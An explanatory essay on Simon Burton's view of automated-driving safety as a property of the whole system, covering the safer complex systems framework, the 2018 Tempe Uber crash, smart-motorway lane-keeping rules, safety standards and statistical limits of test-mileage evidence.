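# Simon Burton on safety, complexity and holistic assurance of automated driving

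## Burton's argument that driving safety depends on the whole system

An automated driving system (ADS) controls a vehicle within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of road, speed, weather and traffic conditions it is designed for. Before such a vehicle goes on sale, its makers need good reason to believe it is safe enough. They present their reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

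Simon Burton, a systems safety engineer, worked on such arguments as Director of Vehicle Systems Safety at the German supplier Robert Bosch. In September 2020 he joined the leadership of Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, to steer its work on safety assurance. He later took the Chair of Systems Safety at York. According to the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024), he convenes the ISO working group on safety and AI for road vehicles and led the project for ISO/PAS 8800, its first standard on the subject.

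*Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021), an article in the IEEE magazine *Computer*, is the fullest short statement of Burton's position. His co-authors were John McDermid and Philip Garnett, both of York, and Rob Weaver, an independent consultant in Canberra. The four had just finished a study of why large interconnected systems fail. Engineering X, a collaboration set up by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, had commissioned it in December 2019. The resulting report, *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), draws on accidents on the roads and in aviation, healthcare, supply networks and several other fields. The article applies the study's findings to cars.

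Burton argues that automated vehicles in public traffic form a complex system in a strict sense of the word. Accidents can therefore arise from interactions between parts of the system even when no part is faulty, and an analysis of the vehicle alone will miss them.

### What "complex" means here

Burton and colleagues call a system complex if some of its behaviours emerge from the interactions between its parts, and if a person who knew only the parts and their interactions would not have predicted those behaviours. An emergent property belongs to the whole system and to no single part. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of "complex", which is difficult or made of many parts, though Burton and colleagues accept that automated driving is complex in that sense too. A system's size has little to do with whether it meets the definition. McDermid and colleagues give the example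 of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules and produce patterns nobody would predict from the rules.

The article uses traffic to illustrate three common traits of complex systems. One is that the system's boundary depends on the question being asked. An engineer assessing a car's performance can treat it as a set of electronic components for sensing the surroundings, making decisions and controlling the brakes and steering. Someone planning a mobility service must also include other road users, the emergency services, the roads and the effect on public transport. Both boundaries are valid, but an analysis that uses the narrower one will miss hazards outside it.

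Complex systems are also non-linear, so similar inputs can produce different responses depending on the system's state. Feedback can push such a system past a tipping point, where its behaviour changes abruptly. For example, steady motorway traffic can turn into a jam or stop-start waves with no evident cause.

The remaining trait is self-organisation. Drivers at a crowded junction form a temporary system when they make way for an ambulance without anyone directing them. Burton and colleagues expect similar but longer-lasting self-organisation around automated vehicles, as other road users adapt to how these vehicles drive.

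### Failure without a faulty part

Safety engineers have traditionally treated failure as the end of a chain of events. A fault in a component puts the system into a wrong internal state, called an error, and the error leads to a failure when the system no longer delivers the service its users expect. Engineers therefore find the components that could fail, work out what each failure would do, and add protection.

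A systemic failure is a failure of the whole system that comes from interactions among its parts or with its surroundings, and it does not fit this chain. A faulty part may contribute but is not enough to explain it. McDermid and colleagues illustrate the difference with two aircraft examples. If a badly made brake seizes and the tyre bursts on landing because the wheel cannot turn, that is a component failure, however serious. They class the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as systemic because the unsafe behaviour belonged to a system that included the pilots, who found it extremely difficult to override the aircraft's automatic control.

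The underlying idea is older than automated driving. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson described safety as an emergent property, using a valve as her example. An engineer can establish the valve's reliability, which is the probability that it will meet its specification over time and under given conditions. But the engineer can't determine whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in.

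Leveson also retells an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had instructions that, if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. It did so when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and the relief valve vented its contents into the air. According to Leveson, every component, including the software, worked as specified.

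Leveson's claim is weaker than Burton's in one respect, and therefore easier to defend, because it does not require the outcome to be unpredictable. A reviewer who compared the alarm rule with the cooling sequence could have seen the danger at the reactor, and Leveson's remedy is to identify and enforce the constraints that keep such interactions safe. Burton and colleagues include unpredictability in their definition. This makes their argument so important for the safety case, but it is also the part most open to criticism.

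### How uncertainty builds up in an automated car

The case for treating driving this way starts with conditions on the street, where other road users do unexpected things, signs go missing, and the same object looks different in rain. Burton's favourite example, in the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020), is Volvo's testing in Australia in 2017. The company had trained its system to recognise large animals such as deer and elk and to predict their paths, but the system failed with kangaroos, which account for 90 per cent of collisions between vehicles and animals in Australia.

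The car observes this environment through sensors, and each type of sensor has physical limits, so the computer receives noisy, incomplete data. Engineers compensate by combining several types of sensor and using machine learning to interpret the data, but the interpretation is also imprecise. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented but realistic example in which a network rates an object in one video frame as 83 per cent likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human eye, it rates the same object as 26 per cent likely to be a pedestrian and 67 per cent likely to be a road sign.

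The car has to act on this basis, and its actions change the scene. The driver behind may brake, a cyclist may swerve, or a pedestrian who was about to cross may step back. These reactions are hard to predict, and the car must then interpret them, so errors at one point can contribute to errors at another. A car can therefore cause an accident even when its hardware has no faults and its software meets its specification.

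Burton (2021), in *Automated driving and safety*, argues that an automated driving system will always perform inadequately in at least some situations, so safe use will depend heavily on measures taken and trade-offs made by operators, managers and governments. Someone has to decide where the car may drive, who supervises it, and how much remaining risk the public should bear.

### What nobody can write down

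A problem of specification underlies the technical difficulties. Manufacturers normally build a product to a written description of what it should do. Fraunhofer IKS's *Complex systems are a challenge for safety* (2021) uses pedestrians to show why this approach fails. A full specification of pedestrian detection would have to define the appearance and behaviour of every possible pedestrian precisely enough for a machine to recognise them all, including people in costume, people carrying ladders and a child half hidden behind a parked van. People know what they mean by "pedestrian" but could not write such a complete definition.

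Burton calls the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states the *semantic gap*. In the 2019 paper, Burton and colleagues trace it to the unpredictability of the surroundings, the unpredictability of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A human driver uses judgement where the rules are incomplete, for instance to decide when it is reasonable to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. Without a human driver, someone must settle such questions beforehand.

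With machine learning, the manufacturer no longer has to write a full specification, since a network can learn from examples what nobody can define. Burton and his co-authors think that this only moves the difficulty, because the manufacturer now has to demonstrate that what the network learned matches what people meant, without a complete statement of that meaning to check it against.

Two years after the *Computer* article, in *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) sorted the resulting uncertainties into three kinds. *Specification uncertainty* concerns what counts as acceptably safe behaviour in every reasonably foreseeable situation, and whether the description of the ODD is complete. It also covers disagreement between companies, regulators and the public about how much risk is tolerable. *Technical uncertainty* is unpredictability in how the components perform, as when a camera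 degrades in fog or a network responds differently to nearly identical images. *Assurance uncertainty* concerns whether the safety case is complete and valid, and whether it will stay valid as roads, vehicles and expectations change.

The pedestrian example involves all three kinds of problem. How much room a car should leave a child on the kerb is a matter of specification. Whether the car detects that child at dusk is a technical matter. Whether a few thousand test scenes are good evidence that it will detect nearly all such children is a matter of assurance. A better camera helps the car detect the child at dusk but doesn't settle how much room it should leave.

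Burton and his colleagues distinguish *robustness*, the ability to cope with foreseen events, from *resilience*, the ability to cope with unforeseen ones. Conventional safety engineering mainly aims to provide robustness, but they consider resilience more important where uncertainty comes from complexity. The article is slightly inconsistent about what resilience involves. Its definition requires a resilient system to absorb the unforeseeable "and remain unchanged", but a few lines later the system may change its behaviour, or even its purpose, as long as it stays safe. The second reading is more useful for a car, because slowing down or pulling over may be its best response to something strange.

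### The extent of the claim

Burton's argument applies to cars with or without AI. The article describes behaviours and failures as emergent, and lists machine learning as one source of uncertainty alongside incomplete knowledge of the system, its boundaries and the models that engineers use to reason about it. Even a car with no learned components would share the road with people who react to it. Burton and colleagues also state that their framework is "not intended to replace existing safety analysis and management approaches", so engineers would still have to show, for example, that the brakes work. The framework adds a way to question where the analysts drew the system's boundary, across three layers: governance, management, and the technical system with the people who use it. Burton and colleagues apply it to the fatal Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

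The definition of emergence behind this argument, behaviour that cannot be predicted from a system's parts, may describe only the limits of the analyst's knowledge. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argues that the kind of emergence engineers usually meet is "just a reflection of ignorance", and that a behaviour stops being emergent once somebody explains it. His example is the traffic jam, which Burton and colleagues also use to illustrate tipping points. If the model of each car includes a rule that in heavy traffic a faster car cannot overtake and has to brake, jams follow from the behaviour of the parts. More refined models even predict the phantom jams that seem to come from nowhere.

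Rushby also gives an ordinary explanation of how correct components can combine into a faulty whole. Suppose engineers prove that components A and B together deliver a property P, and that A and C together deliver Q (A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q). It does not follow that all three together deliver P (A‖B‖C ⊢ P). C may disturb the interaction between A and B in a way nobody thought to check, even though each component does what its own proof requires. For this reason, he notes, the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines. There may also be a further property S that everyone would have wanted if they had thought to ask for it.

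Rushby has the stronger philosophical argument. The Engineering Professors Council's *Understanding emergence in complex engineering systems* classes most emergence in engineering as weak, meaning that someone who knew all the interactions could predict it in theory, even if the computation is impossible in practice. Burton's side has conceded much of this. McDermid and colleagues allow that a simulation with pilots might have revealed the 737 MAX problem, and Burton and McDermid place lack of knowledge "at the core of the definition of complexity". They also soften their account of resilience, from absorbing the unforeseeable to absorbing the "at least, unforeseen".

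The practical argument still holds despite this concession. A safety case can rest only on what its writers know before release. If they do not know how the car and its surroundings will behave together, their case is no stronger just because someone better informed could have known. Rushby himself expects a safety case to deal with this kind of ignorance.

Still, a company that missed a hazard should not be able to excuse itself by calling the hazard emergent, because ignorance can often be corrected. *Beyond Normal Accidents* supplies the right standard: engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of them. Anyone who had looked up Australian collision figures would have found the kangaroos. Their hopping was awkward for the software, but it did not emerge from the car's presence on the road.

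Engineers cannot, before release, measure how other road users will adapt to automated cars. Pedestrians may learn that the cars always stop and begin to step out in front of them, and drivers may learn to cut in. Engineers can guess at such habits and simulate their guesses, but the actual behaviour will not exist until a number of the cars are on the road.

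## Analysing risk across vehicle, company and regulator

The safer complex systems framework is a procedure for finding hazards that begin outside the car, for example in a company's staffing plan or a gap between two laws. McDermid and colleagues developed it in the Engineering X study, and Burton and colleagues then applied it to driving.

### The procedure

Analysts first draw a provisional boundary around the system. For automated driving, Burton and colleagues included the roads and signs, everyone travelling in manual or automated vehicles, the emergency services, the regulations and the responsible authorities.

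The team looks inside that boundary for the causes of complexity, its consequences, and the systemic failures that may follow. This sequence replaces the fault, error and failure of conventional analysis. The team also lists exacerbating factors, which strengthen the causes or weaken the protection, and the controls available at design time and in operation. It uses guide-words to search under each heading, similar to a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team uses set words to ask how a system could depart from its designers' intentions.

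The team repeats the search in three layers. The governance layer consists of the laws, regulations and standards through which a society expresses how much risk it will accept. The management layer covers the companies that design, operate and maintain the system. The task and technical layer contains the machines and the people who use or encounter them, some of whom never agreed to take part. The table gives one prompt for each heading and layer.

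| Heading | Governance | Management | Task and technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of complexity | Multiple jurisdictions | Path dependency | Complex environment |
| Consequences | Regulation lags behind technology | Risk moves from one party to another | Unexpected behaviour |
| Systemic failures | Inadequate regulatory control | Unfair distribution of risk | Authority mismatch |
| Exacerbating factors | Opaque decisions | Casual labour | Disruptive technology |
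| Design-time controls | Community guidelines | Change management | Independent assessment |
| Operation-time controls | Active alerting | Contingency planning | Human oversight |

Path dependency means that a system's history limits what it can do now. For example, a software fault from the 1990s disabled part of Britain's air traffic control system in December 2014. An authority mismatch occurs when people and machines compete for control, as the 737 MAX pilots did with their aircraft.

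Failures can also pass between layers. In the study's model, a failure of governance becomes a fault in the companies below, and a company's failure becomes a fault on the road. McDermid and colleagues add that the real relationships between layers need not run in only one direction and may develop over time.

Finally, the team checks whether anything outside the boundary has turned out to matter. If so, they redraw the boundary and repeat the steps.

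### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo fitted with an experimental ADS, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Burton and colleagues based their analysis of the crash on the investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash. The car had been driving itself on a fixed test route for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph on a dry, lit road. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. The software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian.

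These changes mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its class. McDermid and colleagues explain that each time the classification changed, the software made a new prediction and ignored the movement it had already observed. The car therefore tracked Herzberg until the crash but never detected that she was crossing its lane. According to the NTSB report, as quoted by Fortune (2019), "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

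The system recognised the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, so the software held back any planned braking for one second while it alerted the operator. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* calls this feature "action suppression". According to the NTSB, the design also ruled out emergency braking that could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during tests.

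Only the operator could still have prevented the crash, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The road layout belongs to the task and technical layer too. Brick paving on the central reservation looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north. At the NTSB's request, the city later counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch in 24 hours, though a musical event nearby probably raised the figure. Yet the area's accident records listed no pedestrian injuries or deaths in ten years.

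The management layer explains why so much depended on one person. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars. It rarely checked recordings from the camera pointed at the remaining operator, and it lacked staff with a background in safety management. McDermid (2023), in *Identifying and Addressing Challenges for Safe and Secure Complex Systems*, adds that Uber used non-specialists as safety drivers and that its incentive schemes rewarded them for not intervening.

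At the governance layer, Arizona did not examine a company's safety plans before allowing it to test, and still had no process for doing so when the NTSB reported in November 2019. Federal regulators invited but did not require developers to submit safety self-assessments. Burton and colleagues attribute the loss of control at state level partly to a conflict between accommodating business and regulating it.

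The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed the failings of Uber and Arizona as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a commentary site, found this ranking surprising because research shows that people's vigilance falls even when they monitor automation for short periods. The NTSB's own chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (*Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*, The Express Tribune).

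Burton and colleagues treat the operator's inattention as partly a product of the layers above her. This view is more useful for prevention, because replacing her with another lone operator would have left the same weakness in place. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available during tests.

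### Was the crash emergent?

Burton and colleagues say that both the car's shortcomings and the operator's behaviour "can be seen as emergent properties". In their strict sense of "emergent", the outcome would have to be unpredictable, and the Tempe crash hardly was.

Uber's engineers chose to suppress braking on the assumption that an attentive operator would take over. The company also chose to use one operator and disable Volvo's system. A HAZOP team would have found the fatal combination by asking what would happen if the car did not brake, and then if the operator did not respond. The NTSB refers to Uber's failure to manage the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations.

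The reset of the predicted path is a better candidate. A changing classification does little harm if the software remembers how the object has moved, and predicting a path from an object's class is sensible if the class stays the same. The danger came from the combination, but an engineer who knew both rules could have worked out the result on paper, much as a reviewer could have foreseen the accident at Leveson's chemical reactor. Uber could also correct the software. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

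McDermid and colleagues write that the car's technical deficiencies need not have led to a death. The crash is therefore good evidence that safety depends on the company and the state as well as the car, but weak evidence that such accidents are unpredictable. It does not test the framework either, because Burton and colleagues used it to organise facts that the NTSB's investigators had already found without it.

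### The red X

Automated lane keeping systems (ALKS) were a harder test of the guide-words because there was no accident report to draw on. These systems keep a car in its motorway lane while the driver does something else but remains available to take over. The British government was consulting on them when Burton and colleagues wrote their article, and the team applied the guide-words to the draft rules, existing standards and lessons from earlier accidents. Their themes included liability, drivers' excessive trust in automation, and the transfer of risk from one party to another. Their most detailed example concerns a road sign.

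On Britain's smart motorways, which use electronic signs to control the lanes, a red X means a lane is closed and drivers must move out of it. The ALKS rules under discussion did not cover this sign or require a car to be able to change lanes. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the rules and still sell a car that would continue along a closed lane, perhaps towards a broken-down vehicle. Handing control back to the driver would help only if the car recognised the sign early enough.

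In the framework's terms, the cause is "multiple jurisdictions", because one set of rules covers the motorway and another covers the car. Burton and colleagues say this leads directly to unclear liability. After a crash in the closed lane, the driver could say that the system was in control, and the manufacturer could say that the car met the regulations.

The effects also spread to other vehicles. Manufacturers might handle the sign differently, so one car changes lanes while another carries on. Human drivers who see an ALKS car pass a red X may conclude that the lane is open and follow it. The hazard then involves several vehicles, and no single manufacturer can remove it.

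Burton and colleagues propose two remedies. At design time, the ALKS specification should cover smart motorways and make cars from different manufacturers behave consistently, with regulation to enforce this if necessary. In operation, roadside equipment could "orchestrate" the cars so they all leave a closed lane in the same direction. It could also move them apart to open a path for an ambulance.

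Roadside coordination requires a communication link, which adds a new hazard to the system being analysed because an attacker could use it to send false instructions. A security flaw could also cause a common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables many cars that engineers had treated as independent. When an unconnected car misreads a sign, the error stays with that car, but a false roadside command could reach every connected car nearby. Burton and colleagues call for another round of analysis to address this but do not carry it out. They also do not compare roadside coordination with the simpler option of requiring each car to read the sign and change lanes on its own.

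Like the Tempe crash, the gap between the two sets of rules is not emergent in the strict sense, because anyone who read them side by side could find it. But it may be nobody's job to read both. McDermid, Garnett and colleagues (2021), in *An Initial Framework Assessing the Safety of Complex Systems*, consider safety problems worse in such "ad hoc" systems, which arise when separately designed systems interact in unplanned ways. Other drivers' reactions are harder to foresee because no document describes them. The red X case is better evidence for the framework than the Tempe crash, because the analysts identified a hazard before anyone was hurt.

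This analysis applies to the rules as they stood in 2021. By January 2023, Burton and McDermid were describing the United Nations requirements for ALKS and other automated vehicles as including compliance with all relevant traffic rules in the country of use. Read literally, that requirement covers the red X, but it doesn't specify how the car should recognise the sign or where it should go if the next lane is full. Burton and McDermid also noted that manufacturers still lacked specific guidance on how automated cars should react to emergency vehicles.

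### Fault trees and system-theoretic methods

The framework helps analysts decide where to look, and they then need more detailed methods to examine what they find. A fault tree is the traditional choice. The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it. At Tempe, a collision required three things: Uber's system did not brake (A), Volvo's system did not brake (V), and the operator did not intervene (O). If the three are independent, the probability of a collision is

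P = P(A) × P(V) × P(O).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Uber's system misses one crossing pedestrian in 1,000, Volvo's misses one in ten and the operator misses one in 100. If these misses are independent, there is one collision in a million crossings. Disabling Volvo's system makes its probability of a miss, P(V), equal to 1, which raises the risk tenfold. But the operator's misses are not independent of the car's, because people watch less closely when automation usually works. If she misses half of the pedestrians that the car misses with Volvo's system disabled, the risk becomes one in 2,000, or 500 times the original estimate.

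An analyst can include this dependence in a fault tree only if they already know about it. Fault trees also work best when a component breaks. McDermid and colleagues consider them poorly suited to performance limitations, where a component has no specific fault but still doesn't perform well enough, as with the classification software at Tempe. They see similar difficulties with unknown causes and systems that change over time.

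Burton and colleagues "strongly recommend" system-theoretic methods before ALKS cars use public roads. One is Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), with its hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). These methods treat an accident as a failure of control within a hierarchy. For the Tempe crash, an analyst would draw the state controlling the company, the company controlling the operator, and the operator supervising the car. At each link, the analyst would ask which control was missing or harmful, and whether the party in charge had enough information to act. The link between company and operator would stand out, because Uber recorded its operators but seldom looked at the recordings.

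The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts from normal work. Analysts describe how each task varies from day to day and how it depends on other tasks, such as for timing or resources. They then look for ordinary variations that could combine to cause harm. An operator's glance at a phone and a brief misclassification by the automated driving system may each be harmless alone, but in the Tempe crash they overlapped for more than four seconds.

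Two years later, Burton and McDermid were more cautious, writing that the methods in current standards, including STPA, "do not appear sufficient" to capture the subtle interactions around automated driving. As far as they knew, STPA studies of automated driving had examined the technology and its human operators but not the links between vehicle, company and regulator. They thought both STPA and FRAM could be extended to cover these links and the three kinds of uncertainty.

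Part of this problem comes from how analysts have used STPA, since Leveson's hierarchy already includes companies and governments. A more basic part is that STAMP, as McDermid and colleagues point out, needs a set of objectives against which to judge the system, just as fault trees do. The semantic gap therefore limits STPA as well.

### How well tested is the framework?

In September 2020 the Royal Academy of Engineering tried the framework in two online workshops with 131 participants from 20 countries. Judith Hackitt, who chaired the programme, reported in her foreword to the study that participants found it "broadly helpful". This suggests that people from different fields and countries can use its vocabulary, but it does not show that the framework helps teams find more hazards than STPA or experience does. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same ALKS specification,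 giving only some of them the guide-words, and comparing the hazards and false leads each team reports.

McDermid and colleagues expect their framework to develop from a descriptive tool into an analytical one that could assess a system before use, and eventually into one that helps to generate parts of a safety case. In 2021 they placed it at the descriptive stage and wrote that, to move beyond that, researchers would need to establish which controls work against which causes of complexity. In May 2023 McDermid still called the framework "largely descriptive" and counted only a few examples of its use, mostly retrospective.

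The guide-words also need work. One of the systemic failures listed is "unanticipated risks", which can't help a team find a risk that nobody has anticipated. The categories also overlap, so two teams could produce different charts from the same facts. In the study's example, the shortage of protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic, the analysts entered scientific uncertainty as a cause but acknowledged that it could also be an exacerbating factor.

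The study's treatment of "model mismatch", where a system's internal picture differs from the world, is a better example for future prompts to follow. McDermid and colleagues suggest that analysts ask whether the picture leaves out something the system needs for a safe decision, whether it lags behind events, and whether it conflicts with the picture used by an operator or another system. At Tempe, asking what the picture left out would have led directly to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

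## Building a safety case that admits what is not known

A hazard analysis produces a list of what could go wrong, and many items on it rest on assumptions about people. At Tempe, Uber assumed that the operator would watch the road. In a safety case, an assumption like this becomes a claim that somebody has to support with evidence.

The claim must be precise enough that a test could show it to be false. The company could replace "the operator stays attentive" with "if the car does not brake for a person ahead, the operator brakes in time at least 99 times out of 100, including at the end of a shift" (the figure is invented). It could stage hazards on a test track and check recordings of operators' eyes during ordinary runs. It would also write into the case what it will do if the claim fails, such as adding a second operator or stopping the tests.

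In the 2021 article, Burton and colleagues suggest checking assumptions about the safety driver and how often pedestrians appear on certain types of road. The pedestrian check would have been quick at Tempe, where the city's later count took one day.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses the Goal Structuring Notation, which divides a main claim into smaller ones, with their context attached, until evidence supports each one. One of its template claims is that the developers have completely and correctly identified the relevant operating scenarios. Nobody could prove that for a public road, so an honest safety case also needs an account of how far the evidence falls short.

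### What the standards cover

Carmakers work mainly with three international standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, where a hardware or software fault makes the car depart from its specification, but it takes the specification itself as given. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give the example of potholes in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. Unless the specification requires the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, an engineer who follows ISO 26262 will never write a safety requirement about potholes.

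ISO 21448 addresses this gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk when a system works as built but performs inadequately, or when a driver misuses it in a foreseeable way. Engineers search for triggering conditions, the situations that expose such weaknesses, such as low sun shining into a camera. They then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, and search again. Because some triggering conditions will remain unknown, the manufacturer must also argue that harm from them is unlikely enough. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for that likelihood, does not address resilience to unknown conditions, and considers only technical performance.

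ISO/PAS 8800, the standard whose development Burton led, adapts the other two to machine learning. Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework behind BMW's first system to let drivers take their eyes off the road. They argue that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves a gap because it assumes somebody has already converted the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each component. ISO 21448 calls for this step but is vague about how to do it.

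### Five principles that machine learning strains

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, gives the most recent version of Burton's position. It compares machine learning with five established principles of software safety and concludes that machine learning falls short of them all.

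Engineers are supposed to begin with requirements that cover every way the software could contribute to a hazard. With machine learning, they run into the semantic gap. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists what is missing from the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road": a definition of a pedestrian, the distance at which the car must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misclassifications in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

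Engineers should preserve the intent of the requirements as they divide them among smaller parts. A reviewer of ordinary software can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but in a neural network, training data replace the detailed design, and a requirement about children at dusk does not correspond to any identifiable group of weights.

Engineers must also show that the finished software satisfies its requirements. Burton writes the ideal as a contract:

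∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The output of the system M must meet the guarantee G for every input i that meets the assumptions A about the surroundings. Nobody can check every possible street scene, so engineers ask whether the guarantee holds for a large enough share of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs on the road. Burton concedes that nobody can fully know those frequencies for automated driving. Every measured failure rate therefore only approximates the rate in traffic.

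Another principle requires engineers to find and control any hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces. They can search ordinary code for known mistakes such as division by zero. But a network's dangerous behaviour may appear only with an input nobody has tried, and engineers may be unable to explain it afterwards.

Finally, confidence in this work should be in proportion to the risk. That is hard to judge for a learned component. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) note that it is often unclear how the usual performance measures relate to safety requirements, what target values to set, and how much confidence to place in the results.

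### Why test mileage is weak evidence

A manufacturer might try to avoid these difficulties by ignoring the inside of the car and counting collisions on the road. Suppose collisions happen at random and at a constant rate, with a mean distance m between them. The chance of driving a distance d without one is

P(no collision) = exp(−d/m).

To be 95 per cent confident that its cars are at least this good, the manufacturer must drive them a distance d, long enough that a fleet with mean distance m would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Setting exp(−d/m) = 0.05 gives d = m × ln 20, or about 3m.

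In their 2025 paper, Burton and colleagues use m = 3.85 million km. The fleet must then cover about 11.5 million km without a collision (they print 11.6 million). A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need 96 days. One collision raises the required distance to about 18.3 million km, even if the cars are as safe as the manufacturer believes.

A large company could manage that, but the required distance grows in proportion to the rarity of the event. For a type of accident a hundred times rarer, such as a fatal one, the same hundred cars would have to drive 1.15 billion km, which would take 26 years.

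Software updates add to the problem because the calculation assumes that the car stays the same. After an update, the earlier kilometres were driven by a different system. The manufacturer must start counting again or argue that the change made nothing more dangerous, which requires the knowledge of the car's inner workings that it hoped to do without. A company with a large fleet in service, such as Waymo, can build up long records, but someone must decide to release the cars before those records exist.

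The value of test kilometres also depends on the driving conditions. A million kilometres on quiet, dry motorways provide little evidence of how a vehicle would respond to a child stepping out from behind a van. The 2021 article calls statistical arguments from test mileage unfeasible and ineffective, partly because road tests rarely cover enough critical situations. Engineers can repeat those situations at will in simulation, but they have to show that the simulated results carry over to real roads.

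### What 40,000 tests are worth

Evidence about individual components can reduce the amount of test driving needed, but that evidence is also uncertain. The 2025 paper gives an example in which a component must achieve a recall of at least 98 per cent, meaning that it detects at least 98 per cent of the relevant objects. It succeeds in 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a measured recall of 99.5 per cent. Random variation in a sample of this size would shift the figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the component appears to meet the requirement comfortably.

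But people may have labelled some of the test images wrongly, and the images may not represent the roads where the car will drive. When Burton and colleagues account for these doubts, the estimate drops to 98.76 per cent and the lower confidence bound falls below the 98 per cent target. The evidence is then too weak to show that the component meets the requirement, even though the component is no worse than before.

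The method behind this result is subjective logic, which keeps "probably fails" separate from "don't know". An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, calculate them from r successes and s failures:

- belief b = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief d = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

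More tests therefore leave less uncertainty. The analyst then forms a second opinion, about how far to trust the test itself, and uses it to discount the first. If t is the belief that the test is sound, belief b shrinks to t × b, disbelief d shrinks to t × d, and the amount removed from both becomes uncertainty. To get a single estimate, the analyst counts a share of the uncertainty as success. This share, called the base rate, is usually one half when there is no better information.

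Under Herd and Burton's formulas, a recall of 99.5 per cent becomes an estimate of 98.76 per cent when total trust in the labels and the test set is 98.5 per cent. Multiplying the two figures would give 98.0 per cent, because multiplication treats every doubtful result as a failure. The formulas also widen the range around the estimate considerably, leaving the opinion about as vague as one formed from 130 fully trusted tests.

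This severe discount depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the level of trust. It also depends on the base rate, which could put the estimate anywhere from 98.0 to 99.5 per cent at the same level of trust. Herd and Burton accept that researchers still need to check how well the distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. The 98.76 per cent figure is not a measurement, but it is useful because it makes the engineers' doubts visible.

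Herd and Burton also tried the method on a real network, which they had trained to recognise German traffic signs. The network found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98 per cent. After they allowed for the small sample and for the network's calibration (how closely its confidence scores match its actual accuracy), the lower end of the 95 per cent range for recall was 94 per cent. This lower end fell to about 91 per cent if the test data covered 99 per cent of the specified combinations of conditions, and to 70 per cent if they covered 90 per cent.

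A single overall figure can also hide a local weakness, for instance at night. *CUBICS* (2026) applies subjective logic to each driving situation separately. In person detection, this revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that the overall figure had hidden.

### Ways to reduce the uncertainty

One remedy is to make the requirements for learned components traceable, and McDermid and colleagues describe a procedure called AMLAS for doing so. It starts from the component's role in the vehicle, derives performance and robustness requirements from that role, and checks whether the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Separate analyses connect the component to the car as a whole. One covers errors in the car's picture of its surroundings that could lead to a dangerous decision, and another covers decisions that would be dangerous even if the picture were perfect. The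 component's safety case then becomes a branch of the case for the whole system.

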